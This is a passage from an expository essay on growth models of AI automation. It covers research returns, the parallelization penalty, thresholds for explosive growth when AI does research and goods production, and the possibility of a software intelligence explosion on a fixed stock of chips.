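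The ratio is completely independent of λ only if technology grew at a constant rate, but American TFP growth fell by a little under half over the period. If the idea equation must also account for that slowdown, then in the working paper's numbers λ·4.3 − β·1.5 must equal about −0.8. At λ = 1 this gives β = 3.4 and r = 0.29, and at λ = 0.2 it gives β = 1.1 and r = 0.18. A heavy penalty lowers the estimate of r under this assumption, but 0.18 is still three times the double-counted figure. If the slowdown had some other cause, the estimate of r does not change.

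### When λ matters by itself

The penalty shows most clearly after a sudden jump in research input. Suppose technology has been growing by 1.4 percent a year, which means a doubling every 50 years, and AI then raises research input a hundredfold overnight and holds it there. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, technology doubles in less than two years, and the next doubling takes 15 more. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.62, the first doubling takes about 25 years and the second 38. Technology in the second case overtakes the first after roughly 110 years, because research problems get harder more slowly. Predicting growth in the first decade after AI automates research therefore requires a value for λ, which the long-run data don't provide.

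λ also affects the date of an explosion, as in the previous section. With the measured r of 0.32 and α at 0.8, an economy on its explosive path and growing by 3 percent a year is about 390 years from the explosion if λ is 1, and about 740 years from it if λ is 0.2.

There is also a sound reason to change λ and leave β alone, because AI copies may divide up the work better or worse than people did. Trammell gives reasons to expect either. Today's copies of one model share the same biases, so a large team of them may try the same few approaches. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment logs at once. They also presumably won't leave a leading laboratory to found a competitor that repeats its work, and developers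 could in time make them more varied than any human team.

How much a change in λ could move r depends on what λ was for people. If it was 1, then β is 3.1, and copies can only match or lower the historical r. If it was 0.2, then β is 0.62, and copies that reach λ = 0.7 have an r of 1.13. At α = 0.4 that gives a loop gain of 1.9, and growth explodes. So if the meta-analysis is right about people, AI has a lot of room to raise r, though a λ of 0.2 seems at first to imply nearly the opposite. Experiments with many AI agents working on one problem could narrow the range, provided they separate the effect of duplicated work from the problem's growing difficulty.

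### Less able researchers, and copies that are all alike

If the most able people become researchers first, expanding research lowers the average ability of researchers. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, studied this effect in the United States, where the number of researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017 and their share of the labor force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

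Ekerdt and Wu inferred research ability from earnings because nobody measures it directly. They used a national survey of college graduates that follows the same people over time and records whether research is their main activity. Those who moved out of research had earned less than the researchers who stayed. In their model, this can happen only if the marginal researcher is less able than the average researcher. Earnings among researchers and other graduates have also become more unequal since 1960, which fits a large expansion of college education that drew in people of lower ability. Using these patterns in a model of who goes to college and who then chooses research, they estimated that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent. In a newer version with data to 2021, they again find that it halved.

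A simple count of researchers then overstates how much research input grew. A β computed from that count is too high, because part of what looks like problems getting harder was a fall in researchers' ability. With a simple count starting in 1960, Ekerdt and Wu get φ = −0.8, or β = 1.8. (They cite Bloom and colleagues' published figure as φ = −2.1, which is the β of 3.1.) Correcting for ability makes the model's predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high, which in the notation used here raises r from 0.56 to about 1.03.

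Bloom and colleagues left λ at 1 mainly because spending already gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less. Ekerdt and Wu reply that dividing spending by the average wage undoes this. Total spending is pay per unit of ability times total ability, and the average wage is pay per unit of ability times average ability, so dividing the first by the second gives the number of people. The reply seems right if the average wage is that of researchers. Bloom and colleagues used the earnings of college-educated men in general, so how far the reply applies depends on how closely those earnings track researchers' wages.

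The fall in ability lasts only while the share of the workforce in research rises, whereas the parallelization penalty continues as long as the number of researchers grows. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, so an r that includes the fall in human ability is too low for AI researchers, though λ still applies to them. With α = 0.4 and fully automated research, correcting for this raises r from 0.56 to 1.03 and the loop gain from 0.93 to 1.7, which moves the economy across the threshold.

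This is a large conclusion to infer from wages. In an appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add a check from patents. Among patents granted in the same year, those by inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 40 percent fewer citations than those by inventors who first patented in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu call this only suggestive, because the later inventors may have had less experience or more to learn before they could contribute anything new.

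There is also a bias in the other direction, because Ekerdt and Wu count people but not the instruments, materials and computers that research also uses. Erdil and colleagues note that a count of researchers misses inputs such as improvements in scientific equipment and, for software, the computing power used in experiments. If those inputs grew faster than the number of researchers, total research input grew faster than the count suggests, and r is lower than 1.03. Even if researchers were automated, the equipment would still have to be supplied, and laboratory machines can't be copied like software.

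## Growth when the threshold is not reached

With the economy-wide r of 0.32 and an α of 0.4, G is 0.53 even if AI does all the research, so growth does not explode. Automation still raises the steady growth rate, by an amount that depends on how close G comes to 1.

### The new steady rate

Let the population now grow at rate n. On a steady path, capital grows as fast as output, which in the formula for Y means

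growth of K = n + g_A/(1−α)

The first term is the contribution of additional people, and the second is the growth of output per person. Research input grows at f times the growth of capital plus 1−f times the growth of population, or n + f·g_A/(1−α). Technology grows r times as fast as research input, so

g_A = r·n + G·g_A

Solving for g_A and dividing by 1−α gives the steady rate:

growth of output per person = n·[r/(1−α)]/(1−G)

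With population growth, n, at 1 percent a year, output per person grows by 0.53 percent a year if people do all the research, 0.73 percent if AI does half of it, and 1.14 percent if AI does all of it. These rates are proportional to n, so they halve if n halves. Because ideas cross borders, the relevant n is the growth rate of the world's population. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, ties long-run growth in living standards to the number of people searching for ideas worldwide.

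Population growth still matters when no human does research, because people make the goods that pay for the chips. One percent more people produce 1 percent more output and so 1 percent more chips, and the extra research eventually raises output per person by 0.53 percent. That pays for 0.53 percent more chips per person, whose research adds another 0.28 percent, and so on. In total, output per person rises by 1.14 percent.

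Trammell and Korinek get a smaller gain, from n/3 to n/2, because their version has α = 0, so capital does not amplify technological growth.

### Close to the threshold

Steady growth can be very fast. The table gives the steady growth rate of output per person with α = 0.4 and n = 1 percent. The threshold for fully automated research is r = 0.6.

| r | No automation | Half of research automated | All of research automated |
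|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.53% | 0.73% | 1.14% |
| 0.40 | 0.67% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.83% | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.54 | 0.90% | 1.6% | 9.0% |
| 0.57 | 0.95% | 1.8% | 19% |

At 9 percent a year, income doubles every eight years. The difference in r between the top and bottom rows changes the steady rate by less than a factor of two without automation, but by a factor of about 17 with full automation. Forecasts are therefore sensitive to the estimate of r. Ekerdt and Wu's r of 0.56, before their correction for ability, gives 14 percent a year, while the measured 0.32 gives 1.14 percent, even though both are below the threshold.

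### An estimate from computer vision

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, put numbers into the same formula. They proved that a larger exponent on capital in research permanently raises steady growth, as long as the exponent on researchers falls by no more than the same amount. They then estimated both exponents from 151 deep-learning models published between 2012 and 2021 for two computer vision tasks, image classification and object detection.

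By their estimates, a firm doing this kind of research should spend 29 to 44 percent of its budget on computing. In most American science and engineering, capital's share of the budget is below 20 percent. If all research came to resemble computer vision, they would expect productivity to grow 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year, compared with an average of 1.2 percent from 1948 to 2021.

That is about twice the 1.14 percent derived above for full automation, although here capital does only about a third of the research. Part of the gap comes from a higher assumed return to research, but most comes from how they account for capital. They keep the exponent on researchers at 0.4 and add capital's exponent to it, which makes total research input more productive at the margin. At a capital share of 35 percent, the sum of the exponents rises from 0.4 to about 0.62, and steady growth rises from 0.8 to 2.2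 times population growth. If capital's exponent were instead subtracted from the researchers' exponent, growth would rise only to 1.1 times population growth. Their own pooled estimates for computer vision put the researchers' exponent at 0.28 to 0.30, which looks more like capital's exponent replacing part of the researchers' than adding to it.

### Tasks that still need people

The figures for partly automated research again assume an elasticity of substitution of 1. Aghion and colleagues show that if the elasticity is lower, a one-time increase in the automated share raises the level of technology but does not change its long-run growth rate. In the example, growth with half of research automated would return to 0.53 percent.

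If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as adding researchers. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 0.5 percent of the remaining tasks a year adds 1 percentage point to the growth of effective research input. Steady growth is then 1.07 percent a year, almost the rate with full automation. Automating faster cannot raise long-run growth above 1.14 percent, because the supply of capital then limits it.

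It is unclear how low the elasticity is. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates from computer vision data are close to 1. But their method approximates the research formula around an elasticity of 1, so it may be inaccurate if the true value is far from 1. Computer vision researchers may also be easier to replace with computing power than researchers who work on, say, clinical trials.

### Why growth today is faster than the formula's starting value

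Without automation, the formula gives growth of 0.53 percent a year, but American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year. The formula assumes that research input grows only as fast as the population, but in the United States research input has grown by 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s. Multiplying that rate by r and dividing by 1−α gives 2.3 percent, close to the actual growth in income.

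Jones (2021) estimates that growth in ideas supplies 1 of the 2 percentage points of growth, and that 0.7 points of that come from the rising share of people who do research. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He assumed a return to research of one third and a labor force growing by 1 percent a year, and attributed the rest of the growth in ideas to the rising research share.

*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) reports that research input grows by 4.2 percent a year and ideas by 1.61 percent, which gives a return of 0.38. This return already includes the response of capital, so it corresponds to r/(1−α), which the formula above sets to 0.53. With 0.38 instead, steady growth is 0.38 percent without automation and 0.61 percent with full automation.

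On any of these figures, fully automating research offsets only part of the growth lost once the research share stops rising.

### A constant population

If n is zero, the steady growth rate is also zero. Below the threshold, automated research then raises the level of income but does not produce lasting exponential growth.

Income does not stop rising, though. When capital keeps pace with output, the idea equation becomes

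g_A proportional to A^(−β(1−G))

Technology then grows as a power of time, and so does output per person:

output per person proportional to t^p, with p = 1/(β·(1−α)·(1−G))

At λ = 1, and therefore β = 3.1, p is 0.53 without automation and 1.14 with full automation. The growth rate is p/t, which falls toward zero in both cases, but more slowly with automation. Suppose growth is 2 percent a year when the population stops growing. It drops to 1 percent after about 27 years if people do the research and after about 57 years if AI does. After a century, income is roughly 2.3 times its starting level without automation and 3.2 times with it. At a constant 2 percent, it would have risen about sevenfold.

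A heavier parallelization penalty surprisingly raises growth here. If λ is 0.2 and r is still 0.32, problems get harder much more slowly, and income after a century is about 4.5 times its starting level without automation and 5.6 times with it.

Automation also makes extra research effort worth more. Doubling the number of human researchers for good eventually raises income by about 45 percent. If research is fully automated, doubling the chips assigned to it eventually raises income 2.2 times, because the added output pays for more chips. (Both figures ignore the people or chips taken away from making goods.)

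### How fast growth approaches the new rate

As before, the growth rate of technology changes at the percentage rate λ·g_R − β·g_A. In a below-threshold economy where capital keeps pace with output, research input grows at n + f·g_A/(1−α), and the expression becomes

λ·n − β·(1−G)·g_A

The growth rate stops changing once it reaches its steady level. Below that level, it can rise by at most a fraction λ·n of itself each year, which is 1 percent when λ = 1 and n = 1 percent. Even at that maximum, going from 0.53 to 0.535 percent growth takes about a year. Automation raises the steady level but not the maximum, and a heavier parallelization penalty lowers the maximum.

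In the first pair of columns below, AI systems take over all research and initially supply as much research input as the people they replace. In the second pair, they initially supply ten times as much. Every economy has r = 0.32, α = 0.4, n = 1 percent and a depreciation rate of 5 percent, and starts from steady growth of 0.53 percent. The calculations include changes in capital and technology over time, including the lag of capital behind output.

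| Growth of output per person | Same input, λ = 1 | Same input, λ = 0.2 | Tenfold input, λ = 1 | Tenfold input, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the switch | 0.53% | 0.53% | 3.4% | 0.72% |
| After 50 years | 0.64% | 0.56% | 2.0% | 0.84% |
| After 100 years | 0.75% | 0.58% | 1.7% | 0.87% |
| Long run | 1.14% | 1.14% | 1.14% | 1.14% |

With the same input, a bit more than a third of the gap closes in a century at λ = 1, but less than a tenth does at λ = 0.2. With ten times the input and λ = 1, growth overshoots its long-run rate and is still well above it a century later. With ten times the input and λ = 0.2, growth doesn't reach the long-run rate. In these two tenfold cases, income after 100 years is about 8 times its starting level at λ = 1 and 2.3 times at λ = 0.2, although r is the same in both.

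The high steady rates near the threshold take even longer to reach. At r = 0.54, an economy that starts from its old steady rate of 0.9 percent, with no jump in research input, needs more than 200 years to reach half of its eventual 9 percent, even with λ = 1. So within the lifetimes of people now alive, the size of the initial jump and λ matter more than the steady rate.

Today's growth is above its steady rate and would also fall slowly. A formula in Jones's 2021 paper gives the time growth takes to fall halfway to that rate. Suppose there is no automation and growth in research input, after decades at a faster pace, slows to 1 percent a year. Technology's growth would then take about 21 years to fall halfway from 1.4 percent to its steady rate of 0.32 percent if λ is 1, and about 103 years if λ is 0.2.

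To gauge how large the jump could be, Trammell and Korinek start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, a rate of tenfold growth in under three years. Spending on information processing equipment is still below 2 percent of American output, so research effort could grow far faster than the economy for some time before the supply of people to build the chips limits it.

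The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain, and brains are not the only input to research, so a tenfold jump is only a guess. If a jump of that size comes, Trammell and Korinek think its effect may last for a reason outside the model. Faster research would also lead sooner to machines that can do the rest of the work, and once AI makes the goods as well, α is no longer 0.4.

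## AI also makes the goods

If AI does all the research but people still make the goods, the loop gain G is only 0.53 at the measured return to research. If AI also does some of the work in factories, warehouses and offices, growth can explode even if research is no more productive.

### The condition with goods automation

Let AI labor do a share f_Y of the tasks that workers do in goods production. Labor input is then K^(f_Y)·L^(1−f_Y), built in the same way as research input, and the formula for output becomes

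Y = A·K^(α + f_Y(1−α))·L^((1−α)(1−f_Y))

The accumulable share, the exponent on inputs that output can buy, rises from α to α + f_Y(1−α). With α at 0.4 and half of the tasks automated, it is 0.7. The earlier threshold still applies, with (1−α)(1−f_Y) in place of 1−α:

f·r / ((1−α)(1−f_Y)) > 1

Multiplying both sides by 1−f_Y leaves G on the left, so growth explodes if

f_Y + G > 1

At r = 0.32, α = 0.4 and fully automated research, AI has to do 47 percent of the goods tasks. If r is half as large, the required share rises to 73 percent. The table gives the share for several values of r from the earlier sections, all with α = 0.4.

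| r | Goods tasks needed if AI does all research | Goods tasks needed if AI does half of research | Share needed if it is the same in goods and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 73% | 87% | 79% |
| 0.32 | 47% | 73% | 65% |
| 0.56 | 7% | 53% | 52% |
| 1.03 | none | 14% | 37% |

At the measured r, automating another 1% of goods tasks adds 0.01 to the sum f_Y + G, while automating another 1% of research tasks adds 0.01 × r/(1−α), or about 0.005. Automating research tasks adds more only if r is above 1−α, and in that case fully automating research is enough for explosive growth even if no goods tasks are automated.

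Steady growth is already fast just below the threshold. With fully automated research and a population growing by 1 percent a year, output per person grows in the long run by 1.1 percent a year if people make all the goods, by 2.5 percent if AI does a quarter of the goods tasks, and by 8 percent if AI does 40 percent of them.

Just above the threshold, the explosion is very far away. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, an economy on its explosive path that is now growing by 3 percent a year would reach infinite output in about 2,000 years if AI does half of the goods tasks. That falls to about 290 years if AI does three quarters of them, and about 170 if it does all of them.

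Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, state the same threshold in terms of the accumulable share, which they call d. Growth becomes infinite in finite time if r + d is above 1, so at r = 0.32 the accumulable share has to exceed 0.68. An economy reaches that share when AI does 47 percent of the goods tasks.

The 47 percent figure depends on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labor in the United States. If the elasticity between tasks is also below 1, automating any share of tasks short of all of them is not enough for explosive growth, just as with partly automated research. The results for full automation don't depend on this elasticity being 1.

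### Why the parallelization penalty does not apply to goods

λ enters the condition only through G. Goods production has no such exponent, because a copied factory, unlike a copied discovery, is worth as much as the original. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on this replication argument, as economists call it.

Doubling inputs to goods production less than doubles output only if some other input, such as land, is not doubled. In research with λ = 0.2, doubling the input gives only 15 percent more progress. For returns in goods production to be that low, the inputs that cannot be copied would need a combined exponent of 0.8.

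Duplication matters somewhat for demand. Extra refrigerators go to new households when the population doubles, but when AI labor doubles the same people have to consume more, and a second refrigerator in one kitchen is worth less than the first. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this objection has some merit, and that it would make very fast growth much harder if AI could not also speed up research. But they point out that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times without new technology.

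### Full automation

If AI does every task in goods production, the accumulable share is 1 and human labor drops out of the formula:

Y = A·K

Trammell and Korinek interpret A here as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. At A = 0.5, a machine takes two years to build another machine. Because capital has no diminishing returns, it grows at the constant rate s·A − δ when technology is fixed.

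Now let AI do all the research too. Leaving depreciation aside, the two equations are

dK/dt = s·A·K

dA/dt = K^λ·A^(1−β)

Dividing the first by the second and collecting the K terms on one side, as in the proof of the threshold, gives

K^(λ−1)·dK = s·A^β·dA

Integrating both sides makes K^λ proportional to A^(1+β) once the starting values stop mattering. Technology is then proportional to K^(λ/(1+β)), and putting this into the capital equation gives

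dK/dt proportional to K^(1 + λ/(1+β))

This is the equation dy/dt = y^(1+ε) from the first section, with ε = λ/(1+β). If λ is above zero, so is ε, and capital becomes infinite at a finite date whatever the value of β. Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion by setting α to 1 in their threshold.

The penalty still affects the date of the explosion. If output on this path is growing at rate g, the explosion is (1 + (1+β)/λ)/g years away. At 30 percent growth, that is 17 years with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, and 30 years with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.62. Lowering λ to 0.05 and keeping β at 3.1 reduces r to 0.016. Growth still explodes, but only after about 280 years.

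With depreciation, machines must also replace themselves faster than they wear out, which requires s·A to be above δ. If s·A starts below δ, capital made by machines alone would shrink, but people's work still produces enough output to maintain some capital. Research using that capital keeps improving technology until s·A exceeds δ.

The economy could also reach full automation without a sudden advance in AI. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, machines that can do all human work exist from the start but are too expensive to use. As capital accumulates and wages rise, building them becomes profitable once capital per worker exceeds the price of a machine worker times α/(1−α). In the United States in 2019, capital per worker was about $390,000, according to Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. At α = 0.4, a machine that did everything one worker does would then be worth building at any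 price below about $580,000, or somewhat less if it wore out faster than other capital.

Explosive growth may not require full automation in every industry. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can make more machines unaided, but making consumer goods still requires people. Capital then follows the same equation as above. Consumption grows α times as fast as capital, and workers keep a constant share of the income from making consumer goods. But this outcome requires an elasticity of exactly 1 in consumer goods. If the elasticity is lower, the number of machines explodes while people's consumption grows only as fast as the technology that makes workers more productive, so Trammell and Korinek set the case aside.

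### Land and other fixed inputs

Some inputs can't be produced at any price, such as land, minerals and sunlight. Let m be the exponent on these fixed inputs, W. (The proof of the threshold used the letter m for something else.) With goods production otherwise fully automated,

Y = A·K^(1−m)·W^m

The accumulable share is 1−m, and the threshold becomes f·r > m. With fully automated research, growth explodes if r is greater than m.

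Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in income at less than 5 percent and see no clear rise in it. The measured r of 0.32 is more than six times that. Even counting the parallelization penalty twice gives an r of 0.06, which is slightly above 5 percent. If goods production is fully automated apart from land, AI has to do only about 16 percent of research tasks for growth to explode at r = 0.32. With λ = 1 and fully automated research, an economy growing by 30 percent a year is about 20 years from the explosion if the land share is 5 percent, compared with 17 years if it is zero.

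Population growth before modern times offers a historical precedent for this threshold. Population grew roughly in proportion to output, because more food meant more surviving children. Labor was therefore in effect accumulable, and the equation above applies with people in place of machines. Trammell and Korinek cite the economist Michael Kremer, who used such a model to explain why population growth accelerated over most of the past million years. Land's share of income in farming economies must have been far above 5 percent, which makes the acceleration more informative, though Erdil and Besiroglu note that researchers dispute how reliable such old data are.

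A fixed input matters much more if research does not speed up. If technology grows at a given rate g_A regardless of capital, output growth settles at g_A/m, where m is the fixed input's share, and does not explode. Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating production with a 5 percent land share raises capital's share from 33 to 95 percent and multiplies steady growth by more than ten. If technology grows by 1.4 percent a year, output growth rises from 2.1 to 28 percent.

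But capital growth can be slow to reach its long-run rate of 28 percent. In this example, the sum of capital's growth and depreciation rates can rise by at most about 1.7 percent a year. If capital grows by 2 percent a year just after the switch and depreciates by 5 percent a year, its growth rate takes about a century to get halfway to 28 percent. Growth would become very fast within a few decades only with a large jump at the start, caused by AI labor that is cheap compared with people.

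The constant share m is also an assumption. If resources are harder to replace than a constant share implies, their share of income rises as machines multiply. Growth starts to slow once that share passes r, or about a third of all income at r's measured value. After that, output can grow only as fast as technology improves the efficiency of resource use. If r is below 1, even an economy with fully automated production and research eventually slows down. Trammell and Korinek still expect a long period of accelerating growth first. They note that estimates of how easily other inputs replace energy are low over a few years and much higher over decades.

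### Fast growth without new technology

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates the transition to full automation with technology held fixed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can. Tasks in the model differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them, and machines can do the tasks below a threshold that rises over time.

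In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, so some always remain, and output grows by about 2 percent a year. In the baseline AGI scenario, full automation arrives after 20 years and growth settles at 18 percent a year. In the aggressive scenario, full automation arrives after 5 years. In both AGI scenarios, growth takes off before the last task is automated. Machines become capable of new tasks faster than the economy can build enough machines to do them, so people keep doing some of those tasks. An additional machine is then a perfect substitute for a worker. Wages collapse at about the same time.

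The 18 percent growth rate depends heavily on saving. Korinek and Suh assume that each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year and that a tenth of capital wears out each year. Their formula then gives a long-run saving rate of 56 percent of output. If people saved 25 percent, capital would grow by 2.5 percent a year, and at 20 percent it would not grow at all.

Two extensions change the long-run result in opposite directions. With a fixed input and no technological progress, growth eventually stops. With automated research and no fixed input, output becomes infinite in finite time if

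f / ((1−accumulable share)·β) > 1

This is f_Y + G > 1 with λ set to 1, since their equation for ideas has no parallelization penalty. Korinek and Suh stress that enough automation of goods production always satisfies this condition, however little of research is automated and however hard ideas are to find. They leave it to others to build a model with both extensions. In the simple version above, the outcome depends on whether f·r exceeds m.

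Erdil and Besiroglu ask what AI labor would have to cost for output to grow by 30 percent a year. They call any growth above that rate explosive, whether or not it accelerates. They also hold technology fixed, and they let savings buy both ordinary capital and AI workers, who do all the work. Growth reaches 30 percent if the price of an AI worker is at most

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate that the computing for an AI worker would also cost about that much at 2023 prices, if AI software were as efficient as the brain at 10^15 computations a second. At 10^16, the worker would cost $150,000, too much for 30 percent growth, though they expect the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years.

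This calculation ignores depreciation, although its price for computing is based on chips that last three years. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if 30 percent of the stock wears out each year, the saving rate has to double to 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial machines that cost around $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be above 80 percent. At a saving rate of 20 percent, output would grow by about 7 percent a year, and depreciation would cancel most or all of that growth. Many workers would need no robot, and robots would become cheaper as factories made more of them, but the result is sensitive to how much of the work is physical.

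A third argument in their paper is that automation could cause a single large rise in output, even without lasting fast growth. If AI does 90 percent of tasks almost for free and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises up to a hundredfold as people concentrate on the remaining 10 percent. A hundredfold rise over a decade would mean growth far above 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think this argument is weaker than the other two, because nobody knows how many tasks would stay expensive to automate or how long the transition would take.

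Neither the cheap AI workers nor the one-time gain requires faster research, so both are reasons to expect more growth from automating production than from automating research. Trammell and Korinek conclude in their review that automating production alone raises growth dramatically in nearly every model, while automating research alone may not.

### What could prevent it

Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine objections to the prediction that broad automation leads to 30 percent growth, and give a range for the probability that each one prevents that growth.

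| Objection | Probability that it prevents 30% growth | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds back AI | 10–33% | The gains are too large for most governments to forgo for decades |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% | There is room for output to rise about a hundredfold |
| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | 30 to 40 years looks like the slowest plausible transition |
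| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of tasks that are hard to replace |
| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Revisions to past output figures show little bias |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | AI workers raise output even without new technology |
| People prefer goods made by people | 1–10% | Output rises about eightfold even on pessimistic assumptions |
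| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them made labor accumulable |
| Physical limits | 1–10% | They are many orders of magnitude away |

For scarce inputs, they start from a rough historical estimate. Growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 since the first farming societies, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped rising with output. Extrapolating from that single case gives a 40 percent chance that another appears before growth speeds up by a further factor of 10. They lower the figure because land and energy look plentiful. Only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land are built up, and they estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. Trammell and Korinek put that ratio above five thousand.

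Capital may be harder to build quickly. China sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent at its peak. Growth of 30 percent would be twice that peak, although AI could help with the construction.

If land or energy becomes scarce once output has grown a hundredfold, the parallelization penalty can make only a limited difference. Starting from 30 percent growth, a fully automated economy on its explosive path raises output a hundredfold in about 10 years if λ is 1 and in about 12 if λ is 0.2. At a constant 30 percent, compounded continuously, it would take about 15 years. The three economies would therefore reach the limit within about five years of one another.

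The low probability for the research objection rests on the calculation with cheap AI workers, which Erdil and Besiroglu say they don't strongly endorse because it simplifies so much. The land threshold supports the low probability better, because with production fully automated, r would have to fall from 0.32 to below 0.05 before the technology loop failed.

If the nine objections were independent and each probability were at the middle of its range, the chance that none of them prevented 30 percent growth would be about 24 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a higher chance, between 33 and 66 percent this century if AI able to do nearly all work arrives, because they argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if AI is very good at solving problems, it will find ways around several bottlenecks at once, and its economic value will make strict regulation less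 likely. They consider any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low.

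## AI software that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips

In the loops described so far, better technology speeds up research only after it raises output and the extra output pays for machines. Chip factories and power plants take years to build. AI software can improve without them, because a company that makes its AI system twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether this loop could sustain itself with no new chips.

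### The condition

Let A now be the level of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers one chip can run, and let C be the number of chips assigned to running them. If AI does all the research, research input is

R = A·C

and the idea equation becomes

(dA/dt)/A = (A·C)^λ·A^(−β) = C^λ·A^(λ−β)

With a fixed number of chips, C^λ is a constant. What remains is the equation dy/dt = y^(1+ε) from the first section, with ε = λ − β. Software becomes infinite at a finite date if λ is greater than β, which is the same as

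r > 1

The capital share α drops out because the feedback loop no longer passes through goods production. The economy-wide r of 0.32 doesn't apply either, because A now measures AI research per chip, not the productivity of the whole economy.

Forethought illustrates the condition with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month, where the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the second and four researchers need four and a half for the third. Progress continues but keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into eight months. In general, each doubling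 takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The example has no parallelization penalty, so λ is 1, and r is 0.63 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the explosive one.

Progress below the threshold can still be fast for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold within a year.

If the number of chips keeps growing, software growth doesn't fade. Research input then grows at the combined rate of software and chips, and on a steady path technology grows r times as fast as research input:

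growth of A = r × (growth of A + growth of C)

Solving for the growth of A gives

growth of A = r/(1−r) × growth of C

At r = 0.5 software improves as fast as the chip stock grows, and at r = 0.8 four times as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued, software with r = 0.8 would eventually improve by 3.3 to the fourth power, or more than a hundredfold, every year. Until then, the growth rate of software could rise at most 3.3-fold a year if λ = 1, and at most 27 percent a year if λ = 0.2.

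### Time to the explosion

Above the threshold, the parallelization penalty sets the date. With ε = λ − β and an initial growth rate g₀, the formula from the first section becomes

time to explosion = 1/((λ−β)·g₀)

For a given r, λ − β equals λ·(1−1/r), so halving λ doubles the wait. The table assumes an initial growth rate of 1 a year, so software initially improves at a rate of 2.7-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. That is close to an estimate for the training efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023, which Forethought takes from the research organization Epoch AI.

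| r | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 15 years | 31 years | 76 years |
| 1.2 | 6 years | 12 years | 30 years |
| 1.4 | 3.5 years | 7 years | 17.5 years |
| 3 | 1.5 years | 3 years | 7.5 years |

The value of λ also determines how much a sudden jump in research input from AI raises the initial growth rate. If AI researchers supply ten times the input of the people they replace, the initial growth rate rises tenfold at λ = 1, which cuts the time until the explosion at r = 1.4 from 3.5 years to about four months. At λ = 0.5 the growth rate rises only 3.2-fold, and the explosion is more than two years away. At λ = 0.2 it is 11 years away.

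It is hard to say how big that jump would be. A company with enough chips to train a leading AI system today could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expects that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first system able to do the work might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would equal only a few thousand experts.

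Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use another set of published estimates, with λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and software that initially doubles every 4.5 months, to calculate that the explosion would come after 16.65 months. A λ above 1 means there is no parallelization penalty. With the same r, the wait would be 23 months if λ were 1 and 47 months if λ were 0.5. Li and colleagues offer their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. When they let improvements arrive at random intervals, the threshold stays the same but the date becomes a range. As the explosion approaches, the uncertainty about the remaining time doesn't shrink as a proportion of that time.

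### Each round takes time

In these equations, an improvement adds to research as soon as somebody finds it. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI development happens in rounds, because a company has to build and train a new system before that system can work on its successor. If each round takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so software can't become infinite by that date, however large the gains are.

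A delay doesn't make r irrelevant, though. Suppose research at any time uses the software of a period D earlier. Since A^β grows with cumulative research, A^β today is roughly proportional to A^λ a period D ago, and taking logarithms gives

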